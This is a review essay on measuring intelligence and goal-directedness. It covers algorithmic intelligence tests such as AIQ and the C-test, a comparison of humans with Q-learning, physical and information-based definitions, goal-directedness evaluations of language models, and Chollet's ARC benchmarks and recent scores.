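Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. For a series of choices, the scores add up. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the score, so the method doesn't require deciding how large rewards should be.

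A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense as a measure of evidence, because reliable avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than reliable pursuit. But it gives a goal and its opposite the same score, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's twins. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which amounts to the definition of a goal as what behaviour tends to bring about.

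If the observer doesn't know a system's goal, an algorithm can search for the goal that best predicts its behaviour. The search has to be restricted, because any system whose actions are completely predictable is perfectly directed at performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this trivial goal by defining goals over chosen *target variables*, such as who gets the cheese, and leaving out the actions themselves. This prevents the stone from being interpreted as rational, but someone has to choose the variables. If they leave out what a system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low.

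Their experiments show that the best-fitting goal can easily differ from the real one. An agent on a windy grid tried to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When it acted perfectly, it scored 37.8 with a one-square target but only 16.8 with a target three squares wide, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the algorithm searched for a goal, the score for the wide target rose to 33.6. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the algorithm identified only those squares as the goal.

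In another test, the agent took a random action a tenth of the time. It scored 2.4 for the goal it had been given and 26.1 for the goal that fitted best. The random steps presumably sent it towards the cliff more often than a noisily rational agent with the given goal would go. The algorithm fitted the behaviour much better with different preferences, so it seems to have treated some of the agent's errors as intended.

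Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how specific a mouse's goal is. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it accept cream cheese, or cheese it could eat only tomorrow? Competition between two mice adds another difficulty. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which. Calculating what each should do given the other's reasoning quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that any score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

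Some answers are still better than others. An experimenter can replace the cheese with cream cheese and see what the mouse does. If "wants any cheese" predicts its behaviour in a dozen new situations and "wants this piece" does not, the first is a better account of the mouse, whoever is observing it. But an experimenter can't test every distinction, and people will tend to test the ones that matter to people.

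The mouse's behaviour in a new situation also depends on its beliefs. It may walk away from cheese because it thinks the cheese is somewhere else. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the limits of what an agent's behaviour can reveal about its beliefs about the world, and therefore about what it might do when circumstances change.

### What counts as an agent at all

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalises these difficulties. It lists four things that an observer must settle before calling anything an agent, and calls them together a *reference frame*:

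| The observer's choice | Why it makes a difference |
|---|---|
| A boundary | A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings |
| A set of causal variables | The same events may or may not appear to originate in the system |
| A principle for which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal |
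| A standard for adaptation | A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs can count as adaptive or as unchanging |

The argument for the second row relies on an earlier method for finding agents in causal diagrams, called *Discovering Agents*. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the problem with the mouse and the cheese. The earlier method finds an agent when the diagram labels some variables as "mechanisms", but not when it describes the same situation without those labels.

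*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof to later work. It shows convincingly that observers have to make these choices, but not that all choices are equally good. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, so observers in different frames can agree on the facts. Nobody has comparable rules for goals. The paper suggests, following Dennett, that observers might choose the frame that predicts or explains best, but leaves open how to justify that choice.

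None of the four choices has to favour people. An observer could draw a boundary around an ant colony as easily as around a human. In practice, people most readily recognise bodies, movements and purposes like their own, so a tester who relies on what looks like an obvious boundary or a meaningful goal will bring that preference into the test.

### Experiments on language models

Language models look like an easier case, since a tester can simply tell them the goal in words. The question is then whether a model that does badly is unable or unwilling to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two:

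goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" asked models to build things out of blocks, such as the tallest possible tower of two. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure each one as often as it liked, with some error each time. The paper also tested parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block, to find out what a model was capable of. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieved half of the 2 cm improvement it was capable of.

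Tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 showed that most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

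This comes close to what a tester needs to tell an indifferent agent from an incapable one. But it assumes that models try harder on the short tasks. A model equally careless on both kinds of task would appear to have little ability and full commitment. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to keep its answers short, it may be pursuing that goal very well when it stops measuring early.

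*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for goals that nobody put in the prompt, and reports that language models have coherent value systems. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same approach, the method fits a utility function to a model's stated preferences, and the fit is better for larger models. Coherence is a fairly weak sign of a goal, though, because a utility function would also perfectly fit a model that always chose the alphabetically first option. The researchers also have to decide which outcomes to ask about, and a model's answers may not match its actions.

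Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids of various sizes. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether getting the key was a goal in itself or the model wrongly treated the key as a means of reaching the square. Looking inside the model offers another kind of evidence.

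To see how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since several moves are often equally good on an open grid. It is also unclear whether the model uses this map, because altering its activity in a single layer, at the positions the network read from, did not change its moves.

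Evidence from inside a system could eventually answer part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which considers only behaviour. If one part of the system stores a target and another searches for ways to reach it, the split between goal and planner is a fact about how the system works. But researchers still have to know what to look for. Arghal and colleagues trained their network to recognise walls, open squares, the agent and the goal because they had designed the task around those things.

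Human observers can identify a language model's goals relatively easily, because the model learned from human writing and its goals are likely to have names in human languages. It is harder to identify the goal of a machine that moves around a building to keep a faint radio signal at constant strength. An observer who records only rooms and furniture will see aimless movement and give the machine a low score, although the same observer will easily notice that a person is looking for the kitchen.

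## What happened when the measure was turned into tests

Nobody can compute Υ, so anyone who wants a score has to replace parts of it. Testers need a complexity measure that a computer can calculate, a sample of environments instead of all of them, and a limit on how long each agent plays. Each replacement is a further choice, and these choices become harder to defend when people as well as programs take the test.

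### Letter series graded by calculation

The oldest of these tests is older than Υ. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo designed the *C-test*, in which people continue series of letters, much as they do in IQ tests. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, give three examples:

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
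| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The series a, d, g, j goes up three letters at a time. The series of complexity 12 alternates letters from a, z, y, x, which runs backwards, and a, c, e, g, which goes up two letters at a time.

Psychologists usually find out how hard a question is by counting how many people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo calculated the difficulty instead, using a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that Leonid Levin had proposed:

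Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }

The extra term penalises running time. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time adds as much to Kt as making the program one bit longer. This makes Kt computable, because a program that runs for too long cannot be the best one, so the search can stop running it. The search is still very slow. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs, even on the C-test's very simple machine.

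Any letter can follow a finite series under some rule, just as 58 can follow 2, 4, 6, 8. Hernández-Orallo therefore used only series whose simplest explanation was much simpler than any alternative. This also made the answers less dependent on the reference machine, since a small change of machine would not make a much more complex rule the simplest one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say that this restriction reduced both problems without fully solving them.

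People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test. That is a good result for a difficulty scale that isn't based on human error rates. The questions may still depend on human conventions, since continuing the series a, d, g, j requires knowing the order of the alphabet.

Hernández-Orallo had planned to give the C-test to machines too. Then, in 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored reasonably well on many IQ tests without being intelligent in any ordinary sense. A similar program could presumably do well on the C-test, and Hernández-Orallo's group concluded that the test might cover only part of intelligence. Legg and Veness also object that the test-taker only watches a series and never has to explore.

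### Random programs as environments

In 2011 Legg and Veness built a test that stays much closer to Υ, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* or AIQ. They avoided calculating complexity at all. They generated programs at random and used each one as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so the sampling itself favours short programs, and the score is a plain average:

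AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V̂(π, pᵢ), for i from 1 to N

Here N is the number of sampled programs, and V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collected in a single run of program pᵢ.

They wrote the programs in BF, a language with only eight instructions, which move along a tape of numbers, raise or lower a number, read, write and loop. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, and they gave each program a record of the agent's past actions. The first number a program writes is the reward, and the next is the observation. Their main substitutions were these:

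| In Υ | In AIQ |
|---|---|
| Every computable environment | A sample, usually of 10,000 programs |
| The environment's shortest program | Whichever program the sampling produced |
| Unlimited computation | 1,000 steps of computation per turn |
| Total reward of at most 1 | Rewards from −100 to 100, with no discount |
| Endless interaction | Up to 100,000 turns |
| An unspecified reference machine | BF |

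Legg and Veness discarded the roughly 10% of programs that exceeded the computing limit, as well as those that never read or never wrote anything. They used one further bit to set the sign of the rewards, as on a symmetric machine, so that acting at random earned 0.

They tested six agents. In runs of 100,000 turns the scores put them in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
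|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Mostly takes the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for later rewards |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and planning with it |

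In shorter runs the scores fell, and MC-AIXI lost its place because it learns slowly. The others kept their order.

Legg and Veness then altered the machine. They changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, lengthened the observations, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and raised the computing limit. The results stayed much the same, but these are all small changes to one language. Legg and Veness say that a language like Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to environments with logical rules, but they tried neither. BF was the only reference machine they tested, though they took some hope from its also being the first. For any ranking of two agents, some reference machine reverses it, so the open question is how much *reasonable* machines disagree, and testing one language gives very little evidence about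 that.

The sampled environments do not look human-centred. About 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found the shortest ones dull. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, they could not make sense of many of the environments. A person would presumably do badly in those, but their paper reports no human scores.

### Agents "expected to be more intelligent"

Legg and Veness judge that AIQ behaved sensibly, "with agents expected to be more intelligent having higher AIQ". That expectation came from researchers who knew how the agents worked, so they were using human opinion to check a measure meant to do without it.

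There is a good defence of this, because people have to check any new instrument on cases they already agree about. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, recall that inventors made thermometers without a precise definition of what they were measuring. Anyone could have seen that a thermometer was useless if it read higher in ice than in boiling water. Once a thermometer has passed such checks, people can trust it over their own skin, for example when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Legg and Veness write that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct, and they claim only that experiments can show the theory behaves as expected in a suitable approximation.

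The expectation also had nothing to do with resemblance to people, since none of the six agents is much like a person. But the check was too easy. Q(0) is Q(λ) with one setting at zero, and Legg and Veness searched for each agent's best settings, so apart from sampling error, Q(λ) was bound to score at least as high as Q(0) on any test. The zero for Random was built in. MC-AIXI approximates the agent that Hutter designed to maximise this kind of score, so its first place in long runs is not very surprising either.

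A more informative check compared MC-AIXI with itself under different settings. Letting it plan more before each action consistently raised its AIQ, while a longer memory for recent events seemed to stop helping after a certain point. More planning should help on any decent test, and that expectation doesn't depend on human examples. But every agent that learned anything in these tests was a reinforcement learner, so if AIQ underrates other kinds of mind, none of the checks could have revealed it. That would require a case where the score could differ seriously from what was expected, and a Spanish-led project produced one in the same year.

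### The same test for people and a program

The anYnt project set out to test any kind of subject on one scale. It started from an adaptive test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed in 2010. They called it an *anytime* test because the tester can stop at any moment, and a longer test gives a more accurate result. The test begins with simple environments at a fast pace, then makes them more complex if the agent does well and slows down if it does badly. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, illustrates why the test must adapt with the example of a maze test that adds one wall at a time. It would soon reach the right level for donkeys, but people would have to work through all the donkeys' mazes before reaching theirs.

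Drawing environments straight from the weights in Υ would also waste a lot of time, because the simplest ones would keep coming up. In many environments, such as those where the reward never changes, every agent would get the same score. The project therefore used only environments in which an agent's actions can still affect its rewards at every point. The environments also had to be *balanced*, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected total reward of 0.

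Hernández-Orallo's design for such environments is a set of cells joined by one-way links. The agent moves from cell to cell, as do two characters called Good and Evil. Good leaves positive rewards where it goes and Evil leaves negative ones. Both follow the same rule of movement, so gains and losses cancel out for an agent that moves at random. The links are arbitrary, so a sense of direction doesn't help. The designers rejected a simpler flat grid as clearly biased in favour of humans and other animals that are born with that sense.

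In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people. They were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each person played in seven environments, from one with 3 cells and 20 moves to one with 9 cells and 80 moves. The whole test took 350 moves, or about 20 minutes. Good and Evil repeated a fixed sequence of moves, and rewards vanished after one turn, so a player had to predict where Good would go next and move there.

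The machine in the comparison was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It took the same 20 tests:

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), but this doesn't show that people and Q-learning are equally good at the task. A calculation from the published statistics shows that the data are compatible with a true lead of up to about 0.09 for Q-learning or about 0.05 for people, so a large human lead on this test is very unlikely.

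The people tested had some disadvantages. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and used the best one, while the people had only a page of instructions. According to Insa Cabrera, most of them said afterwards that they had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, when the patterns were already getting long. Until then they had mostly moved at random.

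### A result its designers did not accept

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought the scores failed to reflect the real difference between it and people. They had no other measurement of that difference. Insa-Cabrera says that people can be assumed superior to the algorithm without any test.

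Hardly anyone would disagree, because people can do many things that Q-learning can't. But the designers were no longer using expectation as a preliminary check. When the score contradicted it, they rejected the score. They could instead have read the same numbers as a finding about people, since Legg and Hutter had suspected that humans might not score very high on Υ.

The strongest independent reasons to distrust the test concern its simplifications. Good and Evil did not react to anything, there was no noise, and a small table could hold every situation that arose. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add in a later paper that the exercises shared nothing that people could carry over from one to the next. Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. They also thought the test was far from Υ, because it drew small networks at random instead of sampling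 from all programs. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people would do on Υ itself.

As a repair, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed a new weighting that favours environments with social interaction, gradual accumulation of knowledge and surroundings that react. Insa Cabrera reaches a similar list by asking how humans became the most intelligent species on the planet, and answers that people relate new problems to old ones, form workable strategies after a few attempts, and cooperate. On this argument, a test should at least include environments where those abilities help.

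The first two abilities would help nearly any learner, so they may well belong in a general test. But if designers choose abilities by adding human strengths until people score highest, the final ranking can't be evidence that people are more intelligent.

One experiment in the thesis shows how easily such additions can change a score. Insa Cabrera put several programs into the same environment, where they could see one another but did not compete for rewards. Q-learning did worse because each arrangement of the other programs now counted as a new situation in its table. A program that simply moved towards Good was unaffected. Adding other programs would therefore lower Q-learning's score, and might put people ahead of it, even when those programs have no bearing on the task.

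Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not think their environments were biased against humans, and said that one could argue the opposite. They also admitted that "any single choice implies a certain bias".

### Fitting the test to the subject

People and Q-learning received the same tasks in different formats. Q-learning received strings such as 101|000|010, which shows which of three characters are in each of three cells. People saw a row of coloured squares on a screen.

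The designers tried to avoid favouring either side. They gave Good and Evil symbols without any obvious meaning, because people would have known to avoid anything marked with a skull and crossbones. They also ruled out letters and other linguistic signs, since only some people would know them. But they wanted people to recognise a reward without effort, so they showed a gain as an upward arrow in a green circle and a loss as a downward arrow in a red one. These signs rely on human conventions about colour and direction.

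The designers told people to collect as many positive rewards as they could, and explained which symbol was theirs and that speed did not count. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid this kind of verbal explanation by using rewards. The designers also hid the running total, because seeing a poor score might discourage some people and motivate others. The instructions did not give people an unfair advantage, because Q-learning is already built to maximise reward. But details of the test could lower people's scores, and several participants complained that the colours of the squares had distracted them as they tried to find out where rewards came from.

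Dowe and Hernández-Orallo turn this practice into a general rule. They define a universal test as one task with an unlimited number of interfaces, one to suit each subject. A fair interface must not add or hide information about the task. Even with fair interfaces, scores can differ, as with the rearranged photographs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect people to do much better with the coloured squares than with the raw string.

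Their solution is to let every agent use the interface that suits it best. Leaving out the choice of task and the length of the test, the score is:

U(π) = the highest score that π reaches under any configuration θ

A configuration θ sets the speed and resolution of the signals. Plants would need a very slow θ. By contrast, a chimpanzee called Ayumu can memorise the positions of nine numbers after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, which is too short for many people to find even one.

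The rule treats all agents alike, but testers can apply it well only to agents they understand. They never try every configuration, so the score they find will usually be too low by an unknown amount. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that finding the right set-up for an animal can take decades. Even people can be misjudged, as when Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, seemed to be in a vegetative state until others realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Human testers know roughly what people can see, how fast they respond and what motivates them, so a human score will tend to be closer to its true maximum than the score of an octopus or an unfamiliar machine. This bias towards humans would remain even if the task itself were neutral.

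Searching longer for a good interface reduces this bias, but the agent may learn from the attempts, and the tester then measures that training as well as the intelligence the agent started with.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo sort tests into five levels by how much the tester knows in advance. At the easiest level, the tester knows where the agent is, how to communicate with it, what it finds rewarding, and the right speed and resolution. At the hardest, the tester knows none of these and must find out whether there is an agent at all. They think a fully universal test of everything in the physical world in a reasonable time is only a theoretical idea, though one may be feasible in restricted settings such as simple virtual worlds.

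### From reinforcement learners to language models

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the AIQ experiments. The scores of the four simple learners agreed well with the original ones, but those of MC-AIXI, which had originally come first, did not. MC-AIXI's original score is therefore the least secure of those published.

Neither AIQ paper tested language models. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, a paper from 2026, did test them, with what they call a "human-agnostic" test built on the same theory of program length. It is closer to the C-test than to AIQ, because it uses sequences and not environments. Each model sees a short string of zeros and ones and has to give a formula that reproduces it. The score is:

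φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of answers that give a real rule, ρ₂ the share that only list the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ the share that just print the string. Each δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much answers of that type compress the string, and wrong answers score zero.

| System | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | All correct, as lists of positions | 0.042 |
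| Claude 3.5 | 6% rules, 14% lists, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | All correct, as printed strings | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | All wrong | 0 |
| The authors' own method | All rules, by design | 1 |

The zeros are poor evidence for Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' conclusion that newer models have become worse at abstraction. A model can score above zero just by printing a short string, as several older ones did. The newer models may have attempted a rule and got it wrong, which scores lower than copying the string.

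Copying may also be the right answer, since the shortest program for a short string with no pattern is often one that prints the string directly. Whether a shorter rule exists depends on the reference machine. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' method searches for rules among a huge set of very small programs, so the test largely measures how well a model's answers match the method's. The factors of 10 and 100 are also choices.

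The test doesn't favour people, and its designers don't necessarily expect them to do well. But the designers replaced human expectation with a standard that their own method meets by design, much as AIXI gets the highest Υ score by construction. They also still appeal to human evidence to support the underlying tools. Earlier work with these tools found that people's ability to produce random-looking sequences peaks at about age 25, which the paper calls compatible with what is known about human cognition.

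SuperARC's scores do not cover models released since, and its sequences do not let the system being tested explore or act. For tests with environments, the published results described here are AIQ scores for a handful of reinforcement learners and one comparison between Q-learning and 20 people from a university department.

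## Definitions that avoid goals and measures that use humans as the yardstick

In every test described so far, people chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. Some researchers have tried to avoid both choices by defining intelligence by what a system can produce, or what it does with energy and information. Others accept that somebody has to choose the tasks, and they openly choose human ones.

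### Counting outputs

A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to ten can answer 100 questions. A pupil who has learned long multiplication can answer infinitely many and has little more to remember. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, treats this difference between memorising and knowing as the core of intelligence, and measures it with a ratio called *intelligence density*:

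I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

C(S) is the length in bits of a full description of the system S, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs S can give in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not make the other's description much shorter. A river's outputs are not independent because it responds to every slope in nearly the same way.

With Choi's estimates of length, the formula gives these densities for multiplication:

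| System | Length in bits | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Table of products up to 10 × 10 | 700 | 0.009 |
| Table of products up to 100 × 100 | 70,000 | 0.0002 |
| Long multiplication, two-digit numbers | 800 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 | 8.3 |

A bigger table has a lower density, while the method's density keeps rising as the numbers get longer. A system *knows* a subject, in Choi's sense, if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same length.

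This yes-or-no verdict has an advantage over Υ because it does not depend on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters description lengths by at most a constant, which cannot stop a ratio from growing without limit. But the verdict separates very few systems, since an addition program, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain all pass. The density itself does separate them, but mostly by how compact they are. Choi puts the brain's size at about 10^14 bits, which gives it a very low density in any one subject, and regards this as a trade-off for breadth.

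Choi says that the measure needs no goals because it captures the capacity that makes achieving goals possible. It also does not require correct outputs. In Choi's view, a system that generalises without limit but gets everything wrong is badly calibrated rather than unintelligent.

Oddly, a program that merely copies its input meets Choi's independence condition perfectly, because it gives a different output for every input and Choi's argument for independence relies on outputs being as unpredictable as the inputs. If the program takes 100 bits, its density is eight times that of long multiplication on the same pairs of numbers. Choi concedes that a truly random source also technically passes, but answers that correctness shows whether a system's capacity is directed at a subject.

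Requiring correctness would also exclude the copying program, but only after someone has specified that the task is to multiply. Choi accepts that correctness is relative to a domain. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0 is correct, and whether a reply in a conversation is correct depends on who evaluates it. Choosing the domain and the evaluator is much like choosing a goal.

### Work, energy and useful information

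Physical definitions start from the fact that every thinking thing uses energy. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, compares what a system causes in the world with the information it uses up in the process:

χ = W / I

Here W is the work that the system causes, minus the work that would have happened if it had stayed passive. The work done by an avalanche, for example, doesn't count towards W for a bystander. I is the information that the system processes irreversibly, such as by erasing a memory. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules of heat, a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. The ratio therefore applies equally to a cell, a brain or a chip.

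Suppose two people each make one equally complicated decision. One boils water for a cup of tea, which uses about 10^5 joules. The other drops a match in a dry forest and burns a few hectares, which releases about 10^12 joules. If W includes everything they caused, the second person counts as ten million times as intelligent.

Fagan avoids this result by describing W as *goal-directed* work, and defines an operator that picks out the part of a system's effects relevant to a goal. The goals are "externally specified". The fire counts for nothing if the goal is to make tea, but for a great deal if it is to clear land. Fagan also draws the boundary of an agent wherever its efficiency is highest, so changing the goal could change what counts as the agent.

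Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that Fagan measures outward effects and not the quality of what a system has learned. Crystals and hurricanes maintain order too, so Djordjevic wants to count only internal structure that is *useful*:

C_u = I(M; Z | H)

efficiency = increase in C_u / energy dissipated

M is the system's internal state, H is its record of past observations, and Z is the future events that matter to its survival or goal. C_u is the number of bits of information M provides about Z beyond what H provides.

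Djordjevic's example has two signals, each of which is 0 or 1. The first determines which action keeps the agent alive, and the second is irrelevant. Three agents learn different things about them over eight rounds. The table gives their efficiency in useful bits per unit of energy, where one unit is the minimum cost of erasing a bit. The last column shows what happens if the second signal is the one that matters:

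| What the agent learns | Energy used | Efficiency if the first signal matters | Efficiency if the second signal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first signal | 16 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Both signals | 24 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The second signal | 16 | 0 | 0.063 |

The best and worst agents swap places, although their memories and energy use do not change. Djordjevic admits that the criterion of usefulness is "a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone".

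For living things, Djordjevic suggests survival as the criterion, which has some appeal because it does not depend on human opinion. But a Pacific salmon swims upstream to breed and then dies, so under a strict survival criterion its skill at finding the river would count against it. Survival does not apply to a chess program, and Djordjevic says that for artificial systems the criterion may be an externally specified goal.

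Djordjevic also measures *adaptive reach*, a system's average success over a chosen distribution of environments. This is close to Υ with the weights left unspecified.

None of these definitions favours humans by design, and the physical ones use units that do not depend on a programming language. But each needs a choice of goals before it gives sensible rankings. That choice determines what counts as "correct" in Choi's account, "goal-directed" in Fagan's and "useful" in Djordjevic's. If people make the choice, they can bring in human interests, just as they can when they choose rewards.

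### Chollet's case for a human scale

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that measuring intelligence requires first choosing a range of tasks, which he calls a *scope*. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no method outperforms any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. He also compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a general fitness factor would show up in test scores, much as g does in intelligence tests. But a very fit person would still die on the surface of Venus, because fitness is general only across the things that human bodies can do.

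Chollet thinks the same is true of minds. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, apparently because the task resembles finding their way around. When researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People also solve two-dimensional puzzles easily, three-dimensional ones with difficulty, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

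Chollet argues that if human intelligence is specialised, calling a system intelligent makes sense only relative to a scope, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He picks the human scope because he thinks it is the only one people can currently meaningfully assess. He explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter, and writes that a human-centred frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

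This argument gives a good practical reason to start with human tasks, but it does not show that a score on other tasks would be meaningless. Testing outside the human scope is possible, since Legg and Veness scored agents on random programs that they could not themselves make sense of. People find it hard to judge whether such scores mean anything because they have few expectations to check them against. But Chollet himself says that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in octopuses and other minds unlike their own.

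His formula measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills:

intelligence = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ P(C) × G / (P + E) ]

The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to a sufficient skill level θ, and P(C) is the probability of that course. G is the *generalisation difficulty*, roughly the share of the solution that neither the training examples nor the system's initial design supplies. P is the system's *priors*, the share of the solution present from the start, and E is its *experience*, the relevant new information it receives during training. Chollet defines all three using Kolmogorov complexity. ω is the value the tester places on the task.

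Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and two systems reach the same skill at it. Both start with a fifth of the solution, so P is 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second, a slower learner, needs 1.0:

- first system: 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1
- second system: 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5

The first is twice as intelligent on this task. Deep Blue would score badly even if the scope were only chess, because its programmers built in most of what it needed.

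The fraction does not refer to people. Human concerns enter through the scope and ω, which Chollet would set high for tasks relevant to human life and at zero for other tasks. Someone interested in octopuses could use different values and keep the rest of the formula. A reader can therefore see and change the preference for human problems, whereas in Υ such a preference could be hidden in the choice of programming language. Chollet's formula still depends on that choice, because the relative lengths of short solutions can vary a lot between languages, which changes G, P and E. Like Υ, it cannot be computed exactly.

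### How ARC uses human performance

Chollet's practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples. It does not calculate the formula. To make the comparison between people and machines fair, ARC is supposed to require only *core knowledge*, the assumptions that people seem to have from birth about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Other primates largely share these assumptions, as Chollet points out, but an AI system that lacks them starts at a disadvantage.

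The latest version, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, receives no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also used program length to compare games, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

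The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the AI)²

According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% of the credit, and time spent thinking does not reduce the credit. The baseline is roughly the number of actions a typical first-time player needs.

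Both the choice of games and the choice of what to count affect how people compare with machines. The designers tested each game on people and kept only the games that met their standard for human performance, which is why humans can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a large human lead on a new version is partly a result of the design. Not counting thinking time, by contrast, favours machines with a lot of computing power.

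AI systems closed the gap within months:

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's official set-up | With the developer's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

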